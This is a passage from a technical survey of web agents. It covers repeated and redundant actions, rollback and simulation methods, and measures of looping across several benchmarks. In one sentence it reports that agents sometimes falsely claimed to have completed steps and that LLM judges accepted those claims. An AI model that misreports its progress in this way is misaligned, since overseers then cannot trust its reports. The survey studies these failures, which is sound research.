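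KTO learns from actions marked good or bad, and DPO learns from pairs. Comparing the two KTO versions isolates the effect of the tree's labels, which raised success by 7.3 points and cut redundant steps by about half a step per run. TGPO's further gain over DPO is less clear because it is only about one standard error, and no version removes just the subgoal reward or just the penalty. KTO with the tree's labels also produced slightly fewer redundant steps than TGPO.

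Much of the fall in redundant steps came from shorter runs, since their share of all steps fell only from 26% before training to 24% after TGPO. On C-WebShop, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, redundant steps fell from 4.95 to 0.97 per run, but supervised fine-tuning alone had already reduced them to 1.26. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) uses a similar graph-distance reward to train search agents.

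### Going back to an earlier page

An agent that can go back may still recover from a bad ranking. WebOperator, a tree search method that Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, first tests the route back in a separate browser tab. It reloads the nearest suitable page, repeats the necessary actions and compares the result with its stored record. If they don't match, it closes the tab and leaves the agent where it was.

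With GPT-4o, WebOperator finished 24.4% of WebArena's 812 tasks within 5 steps, 42.7% within 10 and 54.6% within 20. Some of that increase would occur with any agent, because many tasks need more than five steps. In about 40% of the successful runs, the agent returned to an earlier page at least once.

Dihan and colleagues added the components one at a time on the 155-task version of WebArena-Lite:

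| Version, with each row adding to the one above | Success |
|---|---|
| One proposed action per step | 47.7% (74 tasks) |
| Removal of unavailable and invalid actions | 53.5% (83) |
| Several proposed actions per step | 52.9% (82) |
| Merged duplicates and varied prompts | 54.8% (85) |
| Plain tree search | 51.6% (80) |
| Handling of destructive actions, and reloadable pages | 51.6% (80) |
| Rules for choosing which action to try next | 58.7% (91) |
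| Testing the route back in a separate tab | 60.0% (93) |

Plain tree search lowered the success rate. The largest later gain came from the selection rules. Because these rules favour safe actions, they could lead the agent to try an undervalued scroll even if its score did not improve. The ablation did not test the scorer, which was GPT-4o with Web-Shepherd's checklist formula.

Two other features of WebOperator affect scrolling. If a page's accessibility tree is small enough, WebOperator gives the agent the whole page and disables scrolling, which removes the chance of undervaluing a scroll. It also adds the scores of equivalent proposals, so two proposals of the same action at 0.4 each beat a single alternative at 0.5. This could lead the agent to choose an undervalued scroll that the policy proposes twice, but it could equally favour a repeatedly proposed mistake.

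Going back helps little if the agent doesn't know which action caused the problem. In one failure, WebOperator filled in the address field of a Reddit post, then the title and the text. The site returned a general server error only after the agent submitted the form. The address had caused the error, but nothing on the page indicated this, and the agent repeated the attempt until it failed the task.

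Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, presented a simpler method at the language-technology conference EACL. (This is a different group from the one behind WebArbiter.) After each action, a language model decides whether to continue or go back, and if it goes back, it can choose any earlier page. They compared this with an agent that had only the browser's ordinary back action, and with best-first search, which scores pages and moves to the one with the highest score:

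| Policy and tasks | Ordinary agent | Best-first search | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100 tasks from both sets | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

The proposed explanation for best-first search's weakness is essentially undervaluing. A page on the way to the goal may show no sign yet that it leads there, so it gets a low score and the search leaves it for a page that looks better. With GPT-4o, best-first search switched pages 7.0 times per task, twice as often as rollback.

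On Mind2Web-Live, best-first search earned more partial credit than rollback with both open models but completed fewer tasks. We would expect this from a search that follows visible progress, but the WebVoyager results don't show the same pattern. The comparison isn't a direct test, because rollback changes both how the agent decides to leave a page and where it goes, and the paper doesn't report separate scores for pages on successful routes.

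Rollback also reduced the share of runs that struggled to recover from an error, from 19% to 7%. But it reloads an earlier address, which may not restore unsaved text, so going back in the profile task could erase the new name.

### Simulating the next page

Web PRMs generally score an action without explicitly predicting the page it will produce, as *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* points out. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, made that prediction a separate step. GPT-4o described the likely effect of each candidate action, then scored the described result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent executed the action with the highest average score.

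Using GPT-4o for simulation, WebDreamer raised success on 233 VisualWebArena tasks from 17.6% to 23.6%. A tree search that visited the actual pages reached 26.2% but took four to five times as long. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37%.

One of Gu and colleagues' ablations comes closest to isolating the value of looking ahead. They removed the simulation and had the same scorer judge the candidate actions directly. The agent then did only slightly better than one with no scorer, and clearly worse than the full method, so simulating the results seems to have produced most of the gain. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used only the shopping tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with 114 tasks, of which the full method completed only about eight more than the agent with no scorer.

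A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions to predict the effects of actions. Replacing the untrained version with this model raised success on VisualWebArena from 17.2% to 21.9%, and by four to five points on the other two test sets. Since only the predictions changed, better predictions probably led to better choices. But Gu and colleagues list only clicking, hovering, typing and selecting options as actions in the training data, not scrolling. Neither comparison separates actions that help immediately from those that help later.

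Later systems kept the same basic procedure, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls "propose–simulate–score". The WMA web agent predicts the differences between the current page and the next. According to *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, WebEvolver develops the simulator together with the policy, and R-WoM retrieves outside knowledge to correct outdated or invented predictions.

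*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) reports that simulation raised success on WebShop from 19.0% to 26.0% for GPT-4o and from 14.5% to 24.0% for Qwen3-8B. Training the simulator to preserve the consequences that affect the agent's next decision added another 0.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. The method needs seven model calls per step. The comparison doesn't include a version that ranks the same candidates without simulation, so unlike WebDreamer's ablation, it doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead.

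Simulating further ahead has not solved the problem of longer delays. When Gu and colleagues extended WebDreamer's forecasts from one step to two or three, its advantage shrank. The simulated agent tended to choose useful-looking actions even if the predicted page didn't offer them, so every route began to look plausible. A one-step forecast can show that a scroll is useful if it correctly predicts that the save button will appear. But when opening a login page helps five steps later, the scorer still has to recognise the benefit from a page that shows no progress on the task.

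## How often agents repeat themselves in web tasks

Kim and colleagues listed needless repetition among the most common errors in runs guided by Web-Shepherd, but they did not count how often it occurred. Other researchers have counted repetition, either by asking experts to review whole runs or by applying a fixed rule to every action. Their results range from almost no repeated actions to repetition in about half of all runs. These studies tested different agents and also defined repetition differently.

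### What experts saw in recorded runs

The best evidence from human reviewers comes from AgentRewardBench (2025), from which Zhang and colleagues took some of their test steps. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on tasks from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. An expert reviewed each run and judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated actions unproductively.

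The paper on AgentRewardBench doesn't give an overall rate of repetition, but we can infer one from its results for LLM judges. These include each judge's recall, the share of the repetitive runs that the judge found:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{runs that both the judge and the expert label repetitive}}{\text{runs that the expert labels repetitive}}.$$

The top number has to be whole, so each published recall fits only certain totals. To take invented figures, suppose one judge has a recall of 36.4% and another has 59.1%. A total of 22 repetitive runs fits both (8 of 22 and 13 of 22), while 21 and 23 fit neither. A total of 44 would fit too, because recall alone cannot distinguish a number from its multiples. The counts below are therefore an inference and not a published result. They cover the 1,106 runs in the test part of the collection:

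| Task set | Repetitive runs | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ | 272 | 348 | 78% |
| AssistantBench | 50 | 108 | 46% |
| VisualWebArena | 126 | 276 | 46% |
| WebArena | 114 | 310 | 37% |
| WorkArena | 22 | 64 | 34% |
| Total | 584 | 1,106 | 53% |

A direct count would be more reliable. The documentation for McGill NLP's *agent reward bench*, the software package released with the collection, points to an annotation file that should make this count possible.

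The 53% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. WorkArena++ accounts for less than a third of the runs but almost half of the repetitive ones, and without it the share of repetitive runs falls to 41% (312 of 758). Its tasks chain together office jobs like those in WorkArena, so its runs have more steps at which an agent can get stuck. If the risk per step were the same in both benchmarks, runs about 3.6 times as long would be enough to raise the share from WorkArena's 34% to WorkArena++'s 78%. The longer tasks may also be harder at each step.

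The agents also ran without their past reasoning or error logs, so an agent whose click had failed might have had no record of why. This probably increased repetition. The 53% figure applies to that setup, with models from 2025 or earlier, and agents with a fuller history might repeat themselves less often.

### How well judges detect repetition

On AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were good at identifying repetitive runs, with F1 scores of about 88. GPT-4o mini scored only 58. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's positive labels that are correct:

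$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If 53% of runs are repetitive, a judge that labels every run repetitive has 53% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 69. GPT-4o mini scored lower, so a cheap judge could measure repetition poorly even if a stronger one would be adequate.

Success was harder to judge. None of the 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures according to the experts. One cause was that judges sometimes accepted an agent's false claim that it had completed a step. Repetition is easier to check because the repeated action appears in the record, whatever the agent writes.

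Repeated actions are harder to assess with a PRM than with these judges. A judge can assess the repetition after the agent has clicked the same button six times, but a PRM has to score the second click before the agent makes it, when a second attempt might still be reasonable.

### Loops that return to the same state

A program can also count loops, provided it has a precise definition. *TIDE* (2026), released in February of that year, defines one in two stages. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the agent back to a state it was in before, with no smaller cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A loop is a cycle that the agent repeats immediately, with the same states and the same actions. The loop ratio is then

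$$\text{loop ratio}=\frac{\text{actions in immediately repeated cycles}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

The first attempt does not count as a repeat, because an agent may have to try a route to find out that it leads nowhere. If an agent clicks a button that does nothing four times, the last three clicks count as repeats. If it opens four different products and returns to the search results after each, nothing counts as a repeat, because it did something different each time.

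*TIDE* applied this measure to 17 models on 500 WebShop tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | Loop ratio | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% | 15.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| Phi-4 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.1% | 20.8% |
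| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 43.2% |

The median over all 17 models was 2.1%, so only a few looped severely on WebShop. In every model family with two sizes, the larger model looped less. But gpt-oss-120b looped more than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

*TIDE* calls a low loop ratio necessary for good performance. The two best models had low ratios, but among the weaker models, less looping did not always mean more success. Qwen3-4B looped far less in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before each action, but completed slightly fewer tasks. Phi-4-reasoning looped far more than Phi-4 but completed slightly more tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had essentially no loops and still failed 57% of the tasks.

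An agent also has less opportunity to loop in WebShop than on most real sites. In this test, the agent was instructed almost never to go more than two pages forward in the search results, and to buy the first product on the page if it had fewer than three actions left. A model that follows these instructions will leave many dead ends before it can loop in them.

The ratios may also miss some loops. The definition counts an agent as looping if it opens a link, goes back, and then does both again. But the algorithm printed in the paper replaces its record of the first round trip halfway through the second, so it never finds a match. As written, it would detect only a single action repeated without changing anything. If the code used in the experiments works the same way, a ratio of zero doesn't rule out longer loops.

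Loops were more common when agents operated graphical interfaces. *TIDE* applied the same measure to existing recordings and found loop ratios of 44.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Android phone tasks and 36.8% for a combination of GPT-4o and a smaller clicking model on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Large models also looped. Qwen3-VL-235B had a ratio of 32.6% on the phone tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.4% on OSWorld but 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks.

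These figures depend on an automatic comparison of screenshots, which treats two as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999. A newly ticked box might change the screenshot too little to register, and a useful click would then count as having done nothing. The figures can also miss repetition, because two clicks on the same button count as different actions if their coordinates differ slightly. The gap between 2.1% and 44.8% is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of moving from text to screenshots.

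### Actions that repeat the previous one

A simpler method is to compare each action with the one before it. Shahnovsky and Dror (March 2026) did this in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* for two agents on all 812 WebArena tasks. Both agents used GPT-4o mini. One chose each action as it went, and the other wrote a complete plan first and received that plan again at every step.

A language model identified the repeats, counting an action if it had the same meaning as the previous one, even in different words. Shahnovsky and Dror calculated the repeated share for each run and averaged over runs:

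$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{repeated actions in run } i}{\text{all actions in run } i}.$$

The score is 1 minus the share of actions that are repeats, so higher is better. The published scores are 0.79 for the first agent and 0.81 for the agent with a plan, which means that about 21% and 19% of their actions were repeats.

The agent with a plan probably repeated more actions in total, even though repeats made up a smaller share of its actions. It took 20.2 actions per run on average, compared with 15.0 for the agent without a plan. Multiplying these by the shares gives about 3.8 repeats per run with a plan and 3.2 without, though these figures are approximate because the shares are averages over runs. The share was lower with a plan because the agent also took more actions that weren't repeats, so the difference doesn't show that planning reduced repetition.

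The 21% includes some repetition that was useful or harmless. Scrolling down a long page three times counts as two repeats by this definition, although each scroll may reveal something new. Shahnovsky and Dror also describe actions that failed at first and worked after one or two retries.

Other repeats may come from the setup. In one example, the agent failed to scroll because it wrote `scroll [direction=down]`, which the program running its actions did not accept. But the printed instructions to the agent list the action as `scroll [direction=down up]`, so the agent had some reason to think its version was correct. If it tries the same command again, the repeat is partly caused by the instructions.

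At the same time, a stop rule lowered the figure. A run ended if the agent repeated the same action more than three times on an unchanged page, or if it produced three invalid actions in a row. Suppose an agent takes ten different actions and then gets stuck repeating an eleventh. If the run ends after three repeats, the repeats make up 3 of 14 actions, or 21%. If the same agent could continue to the limit of 30 actions, they would make up 19 of 30, or 63%.

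Among the 96 tasks that required an answer with several parts, 24 runs by the first agent and 28 by the agent with a plan stopped early. Some of these runs were stopped for repetition, but the published figures don't show how many because they combine them with runs that were stopped for invalid actions or reached the step limit.

Shahnovsky and Dror report that the first agent completed 38.4% of all tasks, but only 4.0% to 12.3% of the tasks on each of the five sites. The overall rate can't be higher than the highest site rate, so one set of figures must be wrong. If the site rates are right, the overall rate was probably about 8%, and the 21% comes from an agent that failed about nine tasks in ten.

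### Where newer agents go wrong

Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, from June 2026, tested somewhat newer ones on WebStep, its set of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. OpenAI's agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 82.7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 85.3%. Three small agents completed between 34% and 37%.

WebStep records the state behind the page, such as which filters are active and what information the agent has received. This makes it possible to compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task and find the last state they shared. Failures took three forms:

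- **A wrong turn.** For most agents, including the two strongest, the first wrong action was usually opening the wrong item's page.
- **Finishing too late.** After the point at which the successful run finished, the GPT-5.4 agent spent 64% of its extra actions opening items and 32% searching.
- **Finishing too early.** Agents most often skipped opening an item for details or moving to another page. The two strongest rarely failed to search.

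The late finishes are the most relevant to repetition, but the categories don't distinguish between an agent that opens the same product five times and one that opens five different products.

The action counts give an upper limit on one kind of repetition, clicks that do nothing. Anthropic's agent averaged 14.3 browser actions and 9.3 changes of state per run, so at most about five actions per run could have been such clicks. The true number is probably lower, because a search takes several browser actions but changes the state once. The same limit is about 10 actions for the GPT-5.4 agent and 21 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These limits suggest that the stronger agents wasted fewer clicks, but they don't cover loops in which an agent opens a page and goes back, because each of those actions changes the state.

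*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, got stuck partway through nearly 50% of its runs on WebArena-Lite. The same model had a loop ratio of 0.0% on WebShop. Both results can hold because an agent can be stuck without looping. It might try a different useless link each time, or repeat an action after doing something else in between. WebArena-Lite also uses working sites with more features than WebShop's simulated shop.

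There appears to be no published loop count for the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence suggests that better models repeat themselves less on simple tasks, but they may still repeat themselves on long ones.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The studies disagree about the unit as well as the definition:

| Source | What counts | Share of | Result | Agent and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
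| AgentRewardBench, 2025 | An expert considers the repetition unproductive | Runs | 53% (inferred) | Four models, five task sets |
| *TIDE*, February 2026 | Immediately repeating a cycle | Actions | 0.0% to 36.7% | 17 models, WebShop |
| Shahnovsky and Dror, March 2026 | Same meaning as the previous action | Actions, averaged over runs | 21%, or 19% with a plan | GPT-4o mini, WebArena |
| *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, June 2026, citing another analysis | Getting stuck partway through | Runs | Nearly 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena-Lite |

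The "loop rate" is the share of runs that contain repeated actions, and the "loop ratio" is the share of all actions that are repeats. The loop rate can be high even when the loop ratio is low. For example, if every run has 20 actions, and 53 out of 100 runs contain two repeated actions each while the rest contain none, the loop rate is 53% but the loop ratio is only 5.3%. The loop rate also tends to rise with the length of the run. If an agent has a 2% chance of starting a loop at each step, 18% of 10-step runs would contain a loop, compared with 45% of 30-step runs.

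Even two figures for the share of actions that are repeats may not be comparable. Suppose an agent makes 5 actions in one run with no repeats, and 25 in another with 15 repeats. Shahnovsky and Dror average the share over runs, which would give 30%. *TIDE* pools all the actions, which would give 15 out of 30, or 50%. Long runs that end badly have more influence on the pooled figure.

The definitions can also give opposite results for the same behaviour. These four short sequences are invented:

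| What the agent does | Unproductive? | Counted by *TIDE*'s definition | Counted by Shahnovsky and Dror's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks a dead button four times | Yes | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Scrolls down a long page four times | No | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Opens the same link and goes back, three times | Yes | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Clicks a slow button twice, and it works the second time | No | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

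The two definitions agree only on the dead button. Comparing adjacent actions would penalise the repeated scrolling that a long page requires and would miss an agent that goes back and forth between two pages. Researchers who want to reward agents for avoiding loops would do better with a definition based on states, as long as they can identify the state reliably.

The same problem appears in a real run on one of WebStep's shopping tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B searched for "Books", applied the Books filter, cleared it and applied it again. It then searched for "Leather" twice in a row and made no further progress. An expert would probably call this repetitive. If we count each search or filter change as one action and assume the second "Leather" search changed nothing, comparing adjacent actions gives one repeat in six actions. The loop ratio is zero because the agent did not immediately repeat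 any complete cycle.

Researchers could remove much of this confusion by applying several definitions of repetition to the same runs. AgentRewardBench is a good candidate because researchers could use its expert labels to check which automatic count best matches human judgement. *TIDE*'s method already works on recorded runs, so they wouldn't need to run any agents again.

### A rate for undervalued actions

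None of these studies measures how often a PRM undervalues an action that helps later. Kim and colleagues called this a common error but published no count, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. We therefore can't say whether this error is more or less frequent than repeated actions.

Undervalued actions are harder to count than repeated ones. An ordinary record of a run lists only the actions the agent executed, so it includes a repeated click but may not include an undervalued scroll. To count undervalued actions, researchers would need to save every candidate action with its score and then use rollouts to estimate the value of the rejected ones, at ordinary steps as well as in failed runs.

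The closest related evidence comes from cases in WebStep where agents finished early. The actions they most often skipped were opening an item and moving to another page, which mainly gather information. In one case, UI-TARS-1.5-7B put a dress in the shopping cart without scrolling down the product page to check that it had the required two-year warranty. No PRM was scoring its actions, so the agent neglected a useful scroll on its own. A PRM can correct that only if the policy proposes the scroll as a candidate.

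## What makes agents repeat actions

An agent might repeat a failed action because it no longer has a record of the first attempt, or because it has the record but doesn't use it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TGPO, tested both explanations in *DeLoop*. Their main tests, published in October 2026, use tool-calling tasks rather than websites, so the rates don't carry over directly to web agents. The tasks come from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into puzzles that an agent solves by calling functions one at a time and reading what each returns.

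### The same call with the same result

Chen and colleagues count a step as a loop if the agent makes a call that it already made earlier in the run and gets exactly the same observation:

$$s_t=1 \iff \big(\kappa(a_t),\,o_t\big)=\big(\kappa(a_i),\,o_i\big)\ \text{ for some } i<t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the call at step $t$, $o_t$ is the observation it returns, and $\kappa$ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one such step.

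In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The second and third searches count as loops.

Like the definition in *TIDE*, this one doesn't count useful scrolling as repetition, but it doesn't require the repeat to follow immediately. On a live website it could miss many loops, because a clock or a changing advert would make two otherwise identical pages differ.

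### Missing records and ignored records

To test the effect of a missing record, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, each just before the agent chose its next action. At each point, they sampled eight actions with the agent's latest call and its result in the history, and eight with both removed. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The histories were otherwise the same, so the missing record caused the difference.

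The wording of the record hardly affected how often the agent repeated a call. In a separate test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and in 17.6% when a one-line statement of the call and its result replaced that record. Deleting the record raised the rate to 43.3%.

Context compression can remove exactly this kind of record. When the Qwen agents' histories passed 4,096 tokens, the program kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the model replaced the rest with a summary. These are the loop rates with and without compression:

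| Model | Full history | Compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini row covers the 139 tasks where compression occurred, at a lower limit of 1,400 tokens. Compression made no difference to Llama, which looped often even with its full history. Tighter compression raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 51.0% with a limit of 8,192 tokens to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048.

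But compression explains only some of the loops. In 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's compressed runs, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to have added repeats of summarized calls without much changing how often the agent repeated calls still in its context.

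The 29.0% figure is compatible with the 3.3% from the experiment, although the two count slightly different things. The 3.3% is a rate per step, and a full-history run took about 12 steps. If the agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each step, about a third of 12-step runs would contain a repeat ($1-0.967^{12}\approx0.33$).

The one-line record that the researchers inserted worked well, but better summaries written by the agent helped less than that result would suggest. The loop rate was 62.7% with a summary that included a ledger of past actions and 52.0% with one that listed every executed call. The agent's summaries may have been incomplete, or the relevant line may have been hard to pick out of a long list. Many web agents keep their earlier responses but drop the pages that followed, so the action is on record but its result is missing. Chen and colleagues didn't test that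 combination.

### Frozen after three or six identical actions

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ignore the record of their past actions on web tasks. They ran GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and other models on WebArena, used a script to find runs with repeated actions, and checked by hand that the agent, not the site, was at fault. They then froze each run after the third or sixth identical action and asked different models for the next action.

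A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorted the responses into three types:

- **Unaware repetition.** The agent takes the same action again.
- **Aware change.** The agent mentions the repetition in its reasoning and tries something else.
- **Unexplained change.** The agent tries something else without mentioning the repetition, so the change could be a coincidence.

Zhang and colleagues published the rate of unaware repetition and a mean score, but not the rates of the other two types. The published means fit a scale on which an aware change earns 1, an unexplained change 0.5 and a repetition 0. On that assumption, we can calculate the missing rates:

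| Model | Unaware repetition | Aware change (inferred) | Unexplained change (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 72% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 58% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 57% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 59% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 44% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 38% | 3% |

Every model had the repeated actions in its input, so a missing record can't explain these failures. The rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. They also don't measure how often the models would enter a loop on their own, since each test starts inside one. All of the models are old by late-2026 standards.

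In one example, the agent clicked element 1492 three times, although the page had no such element. Its stated goal was to reach page 2 of the order history, then page 1, then page 2 again. In the response that the judge marked as unaware repetition, it clicked 1492 a fourth time to reach page 1. An agent's explanations can therefore vary while its action stays the same, and a PRM that relies on the explanation might score the fourth click as a new approach.

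### Why an agent might ignore its own record

Agents probably repeat actions partly because language models learn to predict what comes next in text, and in ordinary text a line that has appeared three times in a row often appears a fourth time. A history of identical clicks may therefore make another one more likely, even though the history shows that the click doesn't work.

The evidence that repeating an action makes an agent more likely to repeat it again is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, loops made up 4.1% of the compressed agent's first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. Self-reinforcing repetition could explain this increase, but so could easy tasks finishing early or longer histories containing more calls to repeat. A single record clearly discouraged repetition in the same experiments, so any tendency to copy would have to outweigh that effect only after several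 repeats.

They also tried a standard setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words already in its context. If simple copying caused most loops, this should have reduced them, but the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 65.7%. The setting also discourages necessary repetition, since an agent has to reuse function names and coordinates to act. A cleaner test would give a model the same decision after one, three and six failed attempts. The frozen runs in *MIRAGE-Bench* include two of these points, but the published rates combine them.

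*TIDE* attributes loops largely to overconfidence. The evidence is the entropy of the model's actions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

Entropy was much lower at steps inside loops than at other steps, so the models were nearly certain of the action they were repeating. Overconfidence could cause the loop, or several identical actions in the history could make the next one easy to predict. Measuring entropy at the first attempt, before any repetition, would help distinguish these explanations.

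High confidence explains why a little randomness may not stop an agent from repeating an action. If a model gives the repeated action a probability of 98%, the agent will choose it five times in a row about 90% of the time. When Chen and colleagues sampled actions at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always taking the most likely one, the loop rate rose to 63.3%.

The memory tests in *TIDE* compare agents that have their full history with agents that have only the task and the current observation. Scores are the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over the turns of a run. Agents needed their history on WebShop, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1 with it and 1.0 without it. History sometimes lowered scores on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which the current observation shows everything the agent needs. Phi-4-reasoning scored 48.8 there with its history and 70.7 without it.

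Most of the benefit of keeping history came from about the five latest turns. Replacing the history with the agent's own summary halved Qwen3-4B's WebShop score, from 9.6 to 4.8. These tests measure success rather than repeated actions, but they suggest that keeping more history will not always help an agent act on it.

An agent's observations may also keep it in a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave language models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which lock others in place. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a text description of the parts and had 20 moves to free the target. The researchers then falsified some of the feedback by reversing the reported outcome of a move with a fixed probability.

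GPT-4o solved more trials when some of its feedback was false. It solved 7 of 30 trials with accurate feedback and about 2.85 times as many when 40% of the reported outcomes were reversed, but it did worse again at higher levels of noise. Loops, meaning any sequence of at least three moves that appears twice in a trial, occurred in about 80% of the trials with accurate feedback and were about 26% less common when 40% of the reported outcomes were reversed.

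Zenkri and Brock suggest that a blocked move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model gets the same input again and nothing prompts it to try something new. A false report breaks that pattern. They call this mechanism plausible but unproven, since the noise could also have helped simply by making the moves more random. A web agent is in a similar position after a click that does nothing. But telling the agent it is stuck may not be enough to change its behaviour. When Chen and colleagues added a reminder to Qwen3-8B's input after it got stuck, its loop rate was 58.7%, compared with 57.3% without the reminder.

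### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues report these failure rates for compressed runs:

| Model | Runs with a loop | Runs without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

A hard task can cause both loops and failures, so the comparison doesn't show that loops cause the extra failures. An agent that doesn't know what to do next is more likely to repeat itself and to fail. Hard tasks also produce longer runs, which give the agent more chances to loop.

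The same problem affects the desktop recordings in *TIDE*. On the measure used in its memory tests, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 28.0 in runs without loops and 3.2 in runs with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores differed less, at 9.0 and 6.9. Clicks made up 57% of UI-TARS's looped actions and 31% of Claude's. *TIDE* interprets this as a sign that agents loop because they can't hit the right spot on the screen. That is plausible, but without the share of clicks among all actions, we can't tell whether clicks are unusually common in loops.

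Stronger evidence comes from changing how often an agent loops. Chen and colleagues trained several models to avoid loops and then tested them on new tasks with compressed histories:

| Model | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% |
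| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

If loops caused the whole 17.2-point difference in failure rates for Qwen3-8B, cutting its loop rate by 51.2 points should have raised its success rate by about 8.8 points ($0.512\times17.2$), but the rate rose by 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected rise of 7.1 points, and the actual rise was 7.2.

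Loops therefore look like a symptom of failure in the weaker model and more like a cause of it in the stronger one. A capable agent that escapes a loop may have a better action available, while a weak agent often has none. The close match for Qwen3-14B could still be a coincidence, because a gain of that size is only about two standard errors and the training also changed behavior other than looping.

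The training made agents stop sooner. Qwen3-8B's runs fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. It was no more likely than before to choose the action that had originally broken the loop. Some loops therefore disappeared because the agent gave up or answered earlier.

Shorter runs explain only part of the drop in looping. After training, the loop rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1% among runs of 6 to 10 steps, and from 69.1% to 29.2% among runs of 11 to 20 steps. The reduction at similar lengths is about 2.5-fold, compared with ninefold overall. Loops can also waste most of a run even when they don't affect success. On 164 tasks that the trained agent usually finished within four steps, both versions succeeded in 30.1% of runs, but the untrained agent took 13.0 steps and the trained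 one took 2.7.

### Training an agent on its own loops

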